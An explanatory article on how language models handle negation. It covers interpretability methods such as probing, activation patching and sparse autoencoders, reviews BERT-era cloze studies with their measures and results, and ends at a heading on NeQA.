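# How language models process negation internally

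## What "not" asks of a language model, and how its inner workings are studied

Negation turns a statement into its denial. English negates with words such as "not", "never" and "nobody", with the ending "n't", and with prefixes such as the "un-" in "unhappy". These words and affixes are called negation cues. A sentence's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated, which is separate from whether it is true. For example, "The capital of Spain is not Paris" is negated and true, while "The capital of Spain is Paris" is affirmative and false.

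A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on very large quantities of text shapes these probabilities and teaches the network associations. For example, almost any current model ranks "Madrid" first after "The capital of Spain is". Such an association is a stored fact. Since about 2020, researchers have tested how "not" affects stored facts. Early tests compared only the models' outputs. Later work traces the effect of "not" through the network from one component to the next, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability.

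The prompts "The capital of Spain is" (the original prompt) and "The capital of Spain is not" (the negated prompt) differ by one word. A person who knows the capital of Spain can easily complete either, but the second is awkward for a model that predicts the next word.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, contrast negation with a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of". In that prompt, "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" more likely, and the model can reach the answer by adding their effects. But "not" can go with any concept, so by itself it makes no particular city more likely. Its effect depends on the phrase it negates, and the model has to combine the two.

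The negated prompt also has no single right answer. "Paris", "Barcelona" and "Lisbon" all make true sentences, and so can "a" or "on", as in "The capital of Spain is not on the coast". The words that led to "Madrid" in the original prompt are all still there. According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a model asked what is *not* the capital of Spain should reject "Madrid" but still use what led to "Madrid" to pick something suitable, such as another city.

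### Ignoring the cue, marking it, or computing truth

A model could simply ignore the cue, in which case "Madrid" stays on top and nothing of consequence changes inside the network.

A language model could mark a text as negated without working out whether the resulting claim is true. Such a model would treat "The capital of Spain is not Madrid" as differing from a stored fact by one word. It may well have learned in training that different words tend to follow the negated version.

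Or the model could compute whether the whole sentence is true. Somewhere in the network, the internal vectors would then group "The capital of Spain is not Madrid" with "The capital of Spain is Paris" and other false claims, and "The capital of Spain is not Paris" with true ones.

Four statements are enough to pull these possibilities apart. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this design, with each fact in four forms:

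| Statement | City matches the stored fact | Polarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | yes | affirmative | true |
| The capital of Spain is Paris | no | affirmative | false |
| The capital of Spain is not Madrid | yes | negated | false |
| The capital of Spain is not Paris | no | negated | true |

A network that ignores the cue can sort these sentences only by whether the city matches. A network that marks polarity represents both match and polarity, but neither one determines whether a sentence is true. No weighted sum of the two does either, because a match makes an affirmative sentence true and a negated one false. (Logicians call this relation "exclusive or".) If, over many facts, one direction in the network's internal space has the true statements of both polarities at one end and the false ones at the other, the network must have combined match with polarity.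 Researchers call such a direction a truth direction, and they look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal vectors as input.

A useful version of the test trains the probe on affirmative statements and then tries it on negated ones about the same topic, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does. A probe that tracks truth will still work on the negated statements, but one that tracks whether the city matches the country will get them backwards. For Spain, it will class "not Madrid" as true and "not Paris" as false. This reversal would not show that the network ignores "not", because its internal vectors could still encode polarity along another direction. To show that the network doesn't use "not", one would have to find that adding the word changes neither the predictions nor the internal vectors that produce them.

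*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studies natural language inference, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its experiments support a two-part computation in which the model checks whether both sentences describe the same event and compares their polarities, with the comparison counting only if the events match. A model could do much of this task without using any stored facts, since "John did not visit the museum" contradicts "John visited the museum" whatever John did. Correct judgments about how two sentences relate are therefore weaker evidence than correct grouping of claims about the world.

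According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), an accurate probe shows that vectors correlate with labels but does not establish whether the model uses the information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) could decode the truth of negated statements with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model tested, yet several base models (models fresh from pretraining, before any training as assistants) gave answers that did not draw on that information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that a representation must be coherent as well as accurate to deserve comparison with a belief. For negation, the most basic form of coherence is that a claim and its denial should not both count as true.

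By that standard, a model that merely avoids "Madrid" after "not" has shown very little. A crude predictor that had learned only which words follow "is not" in English would favour "a", "the" or "only", and so would avoid "Madrid" without using any fact about Spain. A model can also produce a sensible alternative without excluding the original answer. In the models that Yoon and colleagues examined, negation weakened the retrieval of the original answer and promoted a candidate that the model tends to favour within the category, such as "Paris", but this preference did not reliably adjust to the answer that had to be excluded. "Paris" is correct when the question is which city is not the capital of Spain, but the same preference would produce a wrong answer when the question is about France.

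### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Studies of where negation is processed in these networks mostly describe their parts using the terms in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes its input from the vector and adds its output back to it. The running sum of the original token vector and the layers' outputs is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Because layers only add, a contribution that raises the score of "Madrid" keeps raising it until another component cancels or outweighs that contribution. This is one reason researchers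 ask whether models handle "not Y" by suppression, lowering the scores of words related to Y, or by construction, building a representation of "not Y" that raises the scores of suitable alternatives.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. At position $i$ a head gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $a_{ij}$, with the weights summing to one, and adds to the residual stream the vector

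$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that the head learned in training. The weights settle where the information comes from, and the matrix settles what the head carries over.

The restriction to earlier positions matters a good deal for negation. In "The capital of Spain is not" the cue comes last, so the vectors at "capital" and "Spain" are exactly those of the original prompt, and any effect of "not" has to arise at the final position. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" the cue comes before the concept it negates, and heads can carry it to "amphibian" and from there, already combined with the concept, to the end of the prompt. Experiments with one sentence form may therefore find a different route from experiments with the other. (BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, has no such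 restriction. Its heads draw on words to either side.)

The second part of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a learned pattern, and the closer the match, the more it adds of its own learned output vector. Some researchers liken this to a memory lookup, with the pattern as the key and the output vector as the stored content.

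After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a logit means little in isolation, and researchers usually work with the logit difference, the score of one candidate minus the score of another. If the logit for "Madrid" is $d$ higher than the logit for "Paris", "Madrid" is $e^d$ times as probable. Since the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head and each MLP layer contributes to that difference, setting aside a rescaling step just before the end.

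### Accuracy and sensitivity

The logit difference makes it possible to separate two things that a simple count of right answers runs together. The scores in this table are invented:

| Prompt | bird | fish | bird minus fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that can fly is a | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| An animal that cannot fly is a | 10 | 9 | 1 |

On the first prompt, "bird" is about 55 times ($e^4$) as probable as "fish". On the second, it is only 2.7 times as probable. The model has responded strongly to "cannot", but it still completes the sentence with "bird", which is wrong.

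Negation accuracy is the share of negated prompts on which the correct candidate outscores the incorrect one. Here "fish" trails by 1, so the prompt counts as a failure. Negation sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the cue moves the logit difference towards the answer that is correct under negation. "Fish" trailed by 4 without the cue and trails by 1 with it, so the pair counts as a success. A model that behaved like this on every pair would have an accuracy of zero and a sensitivity of 100 per cent. The scores in this example are invented, but Zhou and colleagues, who defined both measures in this form, report real models completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

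High sensitivity is good evidence that the model doesn't ignore the cue, but it does little to show that the model computes truth. Suppose that "cannot" only made the model less certain, pulling all scores towards their average. The lead of "bird" over "fish" would shrink on every such pair, giving perfect sensitivity, but "fish" would never score higher. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of the same problem in experiments on a network's internals, where an intervention that indiscriminately damages the model can look like progress towards the right answer. They recommend looking at the individual scores as well as the gap.

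Low accuracy can also mislead, because a negated sentence has many acceptable continuations. "Fish", "dog" and "snake" split the probability that a single correct answer would otherwise receive, and the experimenter may have chosen an unlikely one to compare with "bird". When Zhou and colleagues compared the average score of several right answers with the average of several wrong ones, negation accuracy improved greatly. Measured accuracy therefore depends partly on the choice of candidates.

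### Tracing the effect of "not"

If a model responds to the negation cue and still answers wrongly, some of its components must be counteracting others. Two of the usual methods for finding these components intervene in the computation, and two more translate internal vectors into a readable form.

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. The experimenter first runs the original prompt and saves the internal values, then runs the negated prompt with one value, such as the output of a single attention head at the last position, replaced by the saved one. If the logit difference moves back towards the original answer, that head was carrying some of the effect of "not". Repeating this for every head and MLP layer shows where the cue matters. The two prompts have to line up token by token, so Zhou and colleagues pair "An animal that is not an amphibian" with "An animal that is indeed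 an amphibian", where "indeed" replaces "not".

Patching can also put values from the negated run into the original one. This tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the response to "not", whereas putting an original value into the negated run tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two results can differ. If two heads must both act, disabling either one breaks the behaviour, but supplying only one does not produce it. If either head is enough on its own, supplying one produces the behaviour, but disabling only one does not break it.

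Patching detects only components whose values differ between the prompts. If a component retrieves "Madrid" equally strongly with and without "not", swapping its values changes nothing, so patching misses it even though it may be the source of the wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that using a different metric or corrupting the prompt in a different way can also change the interpretation. Patching can show that a component helps turn the difference between two prompts into a difference in output, but it cannot show what that component does on other kinds of prompt.

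Ablation is a blunter method, in which the experimenter switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, then observes how the model's behaviour changes. This can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but a small change doesn't show that the component is unimportant, because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss. In one earlier experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other parts compensated for about 70 per cent of it.

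Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer an explanation for this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four models that had to judge statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the verdict. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 52 opposed their signal in proportion to its strength, even when the model was running undisturbed. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, so the verdict suffers less than the loss of the neurons alone would suggest. On this account, ablation doesn't trigger a separate repair process. Whether the cause is opposition or repair, a small drop after ablating a head that carries "not" may understate what the head normally does.

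The logit lens reads a model's internal vectors without changing them. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final one. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction at that layer, assuming later layers add nothing. Researchers also apply the lens to the output of single components, to see which words' scores a given head raises or lowers. The lens can show which words a vector favours at that point, but not whether later layers preserve, reverse or make no use of that tendency. In some models it fails to produce plausible words, so an unreadable result does not mean that the vector contains no information.

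Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, namely that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network whose training goal is to rebuild a model's internal vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $f_k$,

$$x \approx \sum_k \alpha_k f_k$$

with nearly all of the coefficients $\alpha_k$ at zero for any given input. Each direction is a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the texts on which it is active and the words it promotes, and in a good case the result is something a person can name, such as a feature that responds to metals.

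Researchers disagree about how far to trust those names. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while still accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoder features can therefore suggest what a vector contains, but a clear label alone does not show that the model computes with that concept. Researchers still need to use patching or ablation to test a feature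 that activates on "not".

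## BERT and the negated fill-in-the-blank tests

Research on how transformers handle "not" began with BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned by restoring words that its developers had hidden in sentences, so it needs no further training to take a cloze test, in which an experimenter removes a word from a sentence and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and BERT-large has 340 million, so both are far smaller than current models. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers used them and a few related models to debate whether language models ignore negation. Much of the debate was about what a test with a gap after "not" can measure.

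### Robins, birds and trees

The sentences in one of the first tests came from a psychology experiment. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Fischler, Bloom and colleagues showed people simple sentences in three pieces, such as "A sparrow", "is not" and "a vehicle", and had them indicate whether each sentence was true. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the N400, a dip in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word. The dip is deeper when the word fits badly with what came before.

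The larger response came from false affirmative sentences, such as "A sparrow is a vehicle", and from true negated ones, such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle". Both examples pair "sparrow" with "vehicle", so Fischler and colleagues concluded that the mismatch between the two nouns caused the response, not the falsity of the whole sentence. They proposed that a reader of the negated sentence first understands "A sparrow is a vehicle" and only then processes the denial.

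Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, chose these sentences to test BERT because people's early brain response to them differs from the answers people give when they have time to think. A model that predicts words without using the whole sentence should have trouble with them too. She paired each of 18 nouns with a matching and a mismatching category, with and without "not", which made 72 items. For "A robin is not a", the candidates are "bird", which makes the sentence false, and "tree", which makes it true.

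Both versions of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in all 18 comparisons without "not", but in none of the 18 with it. BERT-large's five most probable words after "A robin is a" were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". After "A robin is not a", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". Adding "not" had some effect, since "bird" dropped to second place and "penguin" appeared, but the two most probable words still made the sentence false.

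Ettinger called this a test of sensitivity, but in Zhou and colleagues' terms it measures negation accuracy. A model could therefore score zero even if "not" reduced the lead of "bird" over "tree".

Ettinger also used 64 items from a follow-up experiment on people by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg. They had written 16 sentence frames, some of which a person might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and others less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad". The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the true completion was more probable than the false one.

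| Sentences | Comparisons | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative | 18 | 100 | 100 |
| Simple, negated | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural, affirmative | 8 | 62.5 | 75 |
| Natural, negated | 8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Less natural, affirmative | 8 | 75 | 75 |
| Less natural, negated | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has only eight comparisons, so one sentence changes the score by 12.5 points, and it would be unwise to conclude anything from BERT doing better on natural sentences with "not" than without. But BERT got all or nearly all of the natural negated sentences right and none of the other negated sentences, and that gap is too large for one odd item to explain.

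Ettinger thought the frequency of natural statements in BERT's training text was a more likely explanation than naturalness itself. Her two examples fit her explanation. English speakers often say that something "isn't very easy" or "isn't very good", but seldom that it "isn't very bad". A model that had learned only which adjectives tend to follow "isn't very" would get the sentence about smokers right and the sentence about vitamins wrong, without representing either claim as true or false. Even in the natural set, BERT-large's top five completions included "nice", "good" and "romantic" for both "A fast food dinner on a first date is very" and its negated version.

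People show a similar split in their early brain responses. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, report that in Nieuwland and Kuperberg's experiment, the N400 followed truth in negated sentences when the context gave a reason for the negation. Without such a reason, true and false negated sentences produced equally large responses. Haase and colleagues' own experiment used candidate words from the same category, as in "George Clooney is not an actor" and "George Clooney is not a singer". The reversal that Fischler and colleagues had found shrank to a statistically nonsignificant trend, so part of the original effect may have come from pairing distantly related nouns such as "sparrow" and "vehicle".

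Ettinger's simple items reuse that pairing. BERT scored a point on "A robin is not a" only if it ranked "tree" above "bird", although almost nobody has a reason to write that a robin is not a tree.

### Forty thousand negated facts

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a far larger scale. They started from LAMA, a collection of cloze questions that other researchers had built to find out which facts a model stores. Most of these questions come from databases, where a template such as "X was born in Y" turns each entry into a sentence with its last word missing. Kassner and Schütze inserted a negation cue into each template or question. For LAMA's common-sense statements they used a hand-made dictionary of negated verbs, and kept only the 2,996 statements out of 11,458 that were easy to negate. This gave them 42,867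 negated prompts, each with an original prompt to compare it to. (NeQA, a later set of negated questions that larger models answered worse, reuses negated LAMA.)

They measured how much the predictions changed under negation, rather than marking the answers to negated prompts as right or wrong. One measure was the share of pairs in which the most probable word stayed the same. The other was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the model ranks the whole vocabulary with and without the negation cue. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The table shows their results for BERT-large and for ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer, in the version trained on 5.5 billion tokens.

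| Source of the facts | Prompts | BERT-large: correlation | BERT-large: same top word | ELMo: correlation | ELMo: same top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 0.88 | 20.1% | 0.96 | 22.9% |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 0.57 | 0.3% | 0.91 | 7.5% |
| Place of death | 765 | 0.87 | 13.2% | 0.96 | 80.7% |
| Wikidata, one-to-one (such as capitals) | 937 | 0.47 | 22.7% | 0.93 | 56.5% |
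| Wikidata, many-to-one | 20,006 | 0.85 | 45.0% | 0.96 | 89.4% |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 13,096 | 0.89 | 54.2% | 0.96 | 80.5% |
| Common sense | 2,996 | 0.89 | 31.3% | 0.96 | 53.5% |
| Reworded questions | 305 | 0.87 | 41.9% | 0.96 | 53.1% |

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models poorly distinguish positive from negative sentences, and that BERT does slightly better than the rest.

The rank correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. For a vocabulary of $n$ words, where $d_w$ is the number of places that word $w$ moves, the correlation is

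$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_w d_w^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a model responded to "not" perfectly by moving the stored fact from first place to last and leaving the other words in the same order. The stored fact moves down $n-1$ places, each of the other $n-1$ words moves up by one, and the formula reduces to $1 - 6/(n+1)$. With 20,000 words, that is 0.9997. A model that excluded only the right word would look even more "insensitive" on this measure than ELMo did.

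In response to a reviewer's question about the high correlations, Kassner and Schütze took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, such as where Einstein was born, and paired each with a question that had the same template but a different subject and answer. Changing the subject generally disturbed the ranking significantly more than adding "not" did, except for dates of birth and the one-to-one Wikidata relations. This shows that "not" has a modest effect on the ranking as a whole, but handling negation correctly would also require only a modest effect.

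The share of unchanged top words is the better measure, because repeating the stored fact after "not" is nearly always an error. By this measure, ELMo did badly on most kinds of fact. BERT-large is harder to judge. Its top word changed in more than half of the pairs in all but one of the eight groups, which is hard to explain if the model ignores "not". But the new word may not be sensible. For dates of birth, the top word almost always changed, which Kassner and Schütze attribute to the rarity of phrases like "not born in 1950", after which the predictions were often nonsense.

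In their examples, BERT-large's responses to negation varied. The probability of "fly" rose from about 61 per cent after "Birds can" to about 74 per cent after "Birds cannot". "Plato" rose more, from about 22 per cent after "Platonism is named after" to 79 per cent after "Platonism is not named after". "Dog" fell only from 90 to 82 per cent when "A beagle is a type of" became "A beagle is not a type of". But after "Lexus is not owned by", the top word changed from "Toyota" to "Ferrari", which is both true and the right sort of answer. Across the dataset, probabilities were generally somewhat lower after negation. Kassner and Schütze found no probability cut-off that separated valid answers to the original prompts from invalid answers to the negated ones. A cloze test also gives the model no way to decline to answer.

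Kassner and Schütze also reported a few cases in which they thought BERT changed its predictions appropriately. For "The capital of X is", BERT proposed cities, and for "The capital of X is not", it proposed "listed", "known" and "mentioned". For "X was not born in", it sometimes offered countries instead of cities. A writer is more likely, for example, to say that a capital is not known than that it is not Paris. But a model could switch from cities to words like "known" without using the stored fact about the capital.

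In a second experiment from the same paper, Kassner and Schütze put a single misleading word in front of prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly. With "Talk? Birds can", for example, the top answer changed from "fly" to "talk". When the misleading word was one that the model already ranked highly, BERT-large got more than 60 per cent of the answers wrong in most groups of facts. Kassner and Schütze took this as a sign that BERT matches the words in a prompt to similar sentences from training. If so, a short word like "not" would make little difference to which sentences count as similar.

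### Learning "not" from prediction alone

Kassner and Schütze suspected that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in training text. To test this, they trained a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial language in which negated sentences were as common as affirmative ones.

The language had 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, which formed ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". The subjects were divided into ten groups of 20, and all members of a group had the same properties. If a group was good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true for each member. For 140 of the subjects (70 per cent), the training text contained every true sentence, both affirmative and negated. For each of the other 60, it contained only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and Kassner and Schütze kept the missing half for the test. To pass, the model had to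 infer "x is not bad" from "x is good", or the reverse. It could learn to do this from the 140 subjects with both kinds of sentence in the training text, or from the other members of the group.

The model's accuracy was about 0.9 on sentences from training and 0.2 on held-out sentences, with or without "not". An appendix to the paper instead gives a test accuracy that levels off near 0.5, which is chance level because half of the adjectives are right for any subject. The two figures don't agree, but neither is better than chance. A score well below 0.5 would make sense if the model reused the adjectives it had seen with each subject and ignored whether the sentence contained "not". After training on "x is good", it would then produce "x is not good".

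Kassner and Schütze then trained the model further on a different task, labelling sentences as true or false. The false sentences were true ones with a "not" added or removed. After this training, the model classified every held-out sentence correctly.

The result shows that a network of this design can combine a fact with a cue, since neither alone is enough to get the labels right. The rarity of negation also seems to be an incomplete explanation, because half of this language was negated and the model still did not generalise. Predicting hidden words rewards a model for reproducing its training text, and a large network can memorise a few thousand short sentences without relating "good" to "not bad". Training on labels of true and false rewards a model for learning that relation, which is one reason later researchers tried to change what models learn about "not" through extra training.

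It is less certain how far this carries over to real text. The artificial language contained only bare assertions. In English, people use "not" to correct each other, give reasons and explain surprises, so what follows a negated sentence often depends on what the negation ruled out. Someone who writes that the shop was not open will probably go on to say that they went elsewhere. Learning what "not" does therefore helps a model predict English text much more than it would have helped Kassner and Schütze's model predict the artificial language.

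### Is "Birds cannot fly" a mistake?

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) rejected the earlier conclusion in *Context Matters*, arguing that a bare sentence is a poor test of negation for anybody. The sentence "Birds cannot fly" does appear in print. It might be a wrong option in a multiple-choice exam, a remark about some ostriches, or a line of dialogue that the next speaker disputes. People consider "fly" a wrong completion of "Birds cannot" because they read the phrase as if it came from a biology lesson. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, but people rarely have a reason to write it. A model that estimates what people write could therefore reasonably rank "fly" first, and this would reveal nothing about how it processes "cannot".

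They attributed the results to the models' failure to settle on the context that people take for granted. A second explanation also fits. A negated blank has many true completions, as Haase and colleagues also point out, so "fly" could stay in first place even if "cannot" lowered its score substantially. Either way, the remedy is to remove world knowledge from the test and have the text itself determine which word is wrong.

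Gubelmann and Handschuh tested models by having them complete sentence pairs such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to". A model's training data can't show whether this Jessica likes sailing. The first sentence rules out "sail", so they called that completion an exactly wrong prediction. They compared these cases with affirmative ones, in which Jessica tries to sail as often as possible and repeating the verb is acceptable.

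They also made the test hard in a new way. For every combination of name and profession, they first gave the model a sentence like "Jessica is a printer and she likes to" and noted which verbs it rated most probable. RoBERTa-large, a model with BERT's basic design but more thorough training, ranked "draw" first. So the test sentence became "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw", and the model had to avoid the verb it had ranked first. In other versions, they used the verb the model had ranked 50th, 100th or 200th.

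The best results came from a RoBERTa-large model that Gubelmann and Handschuh had trained further on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia. It repeated the excluded verb in about 8 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent when the first sentence was affirmative. Almost all the models they tested repeated the verb less often after a negated sentence. The clear exceptions were DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and the standard version of XLNet, whose predictions were often ungrammatical.

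A BERT-large with the same extra training repeated the excluded verb almost 40 per cent of the time when that verb was the model's first choice, but only about 2 per cent of the time when it was the 50th choice or lower. This difference supports the idea that a strong association can hide a response to "not". It also means that a low error rate on improbable verbs shows little about how well the model handles negation, because it would rarely have chosen those verbs anyway.

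Gubelmann and Handschuh also tested whether the models simply avoid any verb that comes after "doesn't". They changed the second sentence so that it was about someone else, as in "Unlike John, Cleopatra does like to". This makes the verb after "doesn't" a good answer, and the RoBERTa models gave it in about 86 per cent of cases. The models were less reliable when an irrelevant sentence separated the two. With "Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining" in between, the best model's error rate rose to about 30 per cent. Gubelmann and Handschuh still thought it justified to say that this model understands negation.

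### A stricter version

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, kept the idea of a context that excludes a word, but found that the affirmative and negated versions behind the optimistic result differed in more than the negation cue. One had "tries to sail as often as possible" where the other had "doesn't like to sail", and words like "so", "however", "really" and "does" were unevenly spread between the versions.

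A rerun of part of the experiment that controlled for the words "really" and "does" showed that they had large effects. With neither word in the second sentence, BERT-large repeated the excluded verb in 3.3 per cent of cases. Adding "really" raised this to 73.6 per cent, and adding both words raised it to 96.3 per cent. Negation reduced repetition in every version, but with both words present the reduction was only from 100 per cent to 96.3 per cent.

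They also pointed out that a model should get no credit for avoiding a verb that it would not have used anyway. In one version, RoBERTa-large repeated the verb in only 31.8 per cent of the affirmative cases. In the other 68.2 per cent, it did not repeat the verb even without "not", but the verb's absence from the negated case had still counted as correct handling of negation.

Their replacement, the Self-Contained Neg Test, uses variations on a single pair of sentences, "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to". For each model, Kletz and colleagues tried 18,200 combinations of name and profession with a list of verbs and kept only cases in which the model filled the gap by repeating the verb, so the starting rate of repetition is 100 per cent. Then they negated the first sentence, the second or both. As a further control, they added "very" instead of a negation to see how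 easily any extra word changes the prediction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model still repeated the verb.

| Change to the sentences | Is repeating the verb acceptable? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She isn't happy to" | no | 96.4 | 55.3 | 72.3 | 35.3 |
| "who doesn't like to smoke" | no | 98.8 | 83.5 | 33.1 | 17.2 |
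| both of these | yes | 98.5 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 56.5 |
| "She is very happy to" | yes | 74.5 | 57.1 | 76.7 | 74.0 |

BERT-base failed outright, because the word "very" changed its answers far more than negation did. With BERT-large, "isn't happy" and "very happy" reduced repetition by almost the same amount, so there is no reason to attribute its seemingly better result to negation. Negating the first sentence strongly changed RoBERTa-base's answers, but "isn't happy" changed them only slightly more than "very happy" did.

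Only RoBERTa-large behaved broadly as it should. Even so, its first choice was the excluded verb in 17 per cent of cases when the first sentence was negated and in 35 per cent when the second was. In the control, where both sentences were negated, it dropped the verb in 43.5 per cent of cases, which is higher than desirable. This is not strictly an error, because someone who doesn't like to smoke may be unhappy to do many other things.

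RoBERTa-large repeated the verb 56.5 per cent of the time when both sentences were negated, compared with 35 or 17 per cent when only one was. If "n't" simply made the model less likely to repeat a nearby verb, a second negation should have lowered the rate further. The effect of each negation depended on the other, which suggests that the model detects whether the two sentences agree in polarity.

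Kletz and colleagues then tested whether the response to negation depends on who the sentences are about, using new cases in which the second sentence either repeated the first person's name or introduced a different person. After a negated first sentence, RoBERTa-large repeated the verb in 36 per cent of cases when the name was the same. When the person was different, it did so in 98 per cent of cases if the two names were of the same gender and 89 per cent if they were not. RoBERTa-base repeated the verb in 87 per cent of cases even when the name was the same, and Kletz and colleagues could not tell whether it had failed to process the negation or had taken the two mentions of the name for two people.

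These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that pretrained models ignore "not" altogether, at least for RoBERTa-large. But Kletz and colleagues tested each model only on cases where it already tended to copy the verb, which for RoBERTa-large were 18 per cent of the combinations tried. More importantly, they removed world knowledge from the test, so it involved no stored fact that the model could represent as false. A model can pass by comparing the polarities of two sentences about the same person, so it could pass reliably without representing "The capital of Spain is not Madrid" as false.

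### Traces of "not" in the surrounding words

All of these experiments used the models' predictions. In *Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations*, Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues (2020) looked for negation in the internal vectors of the same family of models, and found it even where the predictions showed little sign of it. They trained classifiers to tell whether a verb was negated from the vector of the verb, its subject or its object. The classifiers were highly accurate, so some trace of the negation cue had reached the words around it.

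In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) extended this to any word in the sentence. They collected 40,000 sentences that contained one "not" or "n't" and 40,000 that contained none, picked a random word from each, and trained a classifier to tell from that word's vector alone whether the sentence had a negation in it. They excluded the cue and any auxiliary verb that could attach to it, such as "did" or "can", from the words that could be picked. Accuracy was 74.3 per cent with BERT-base, 73.1 with BERT-large, 72.1 with RoBERTa-base and 76.6 with RoBERTa-large, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERT-base, which had failed the Self-Contained Neg Test outright, had the second-highest accuracy.

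The traces were also slightly stronger in words within the negation's scope, the part of the sentence whose truth it reverses, as the grammar of negation would suggest. In "I left because I didn't know anyone there", the scope is everything after "because" except "didn't". Words closer to "not" carry clearer traces whatever their role, so Kletz and colleagues compared words at equal distances from it. The classifier did 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points better with words inside the scope than with words outside it, depending on the model.

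To test whether this was specific to negation, they repeated the experiment on RoBERTa-large with "often", "big", "house" and "wrote" in place of "not". The classifiers detected these words about as well as they had detected "not". Words in the same clause again had an advantage, of 1.1 to 5.5 points, and for three of the four words it was larger than the 2.6 points for "not" in the same model. Since the scope of "not" usually coincides with a clause, the advantage may arise just because the models share information more freely within clauses, whatever the word. The trace would then show that "not" is nearby, as a similar trace would for "house".

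Kletz and colleagues also tested whether the models' word vectors reflect the effect of negation on words like "any". English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books", because this use of "any" needs a negation or something similar. They hid words such as "any" and "some" and trained classifiers to predict, from another word's vector, which of the two kinds was missing. This was harder, and accuracies ranged from 56.6 to 68.6 per cent. When they applied the classifiers to sentences in which "not" permits "any", words inside the scope of "not" again gave better results than words outside it at the same distance. The advantage was 8.7 points for RoBERTa-large and 7.4 for BERT-base, but only 3.1 for BERT-large and 1.4 for RoBERTa-base. BERT-base's vectors therefore reflected the effect of "not" on the choice between "any" and "some" almost as well as the best model's,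 even though BERT-base still predicted "smoke" after "doesn't like to smoke" in almost 99 per cent of cases.

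## NeQA: negated questions that larger models answered worse

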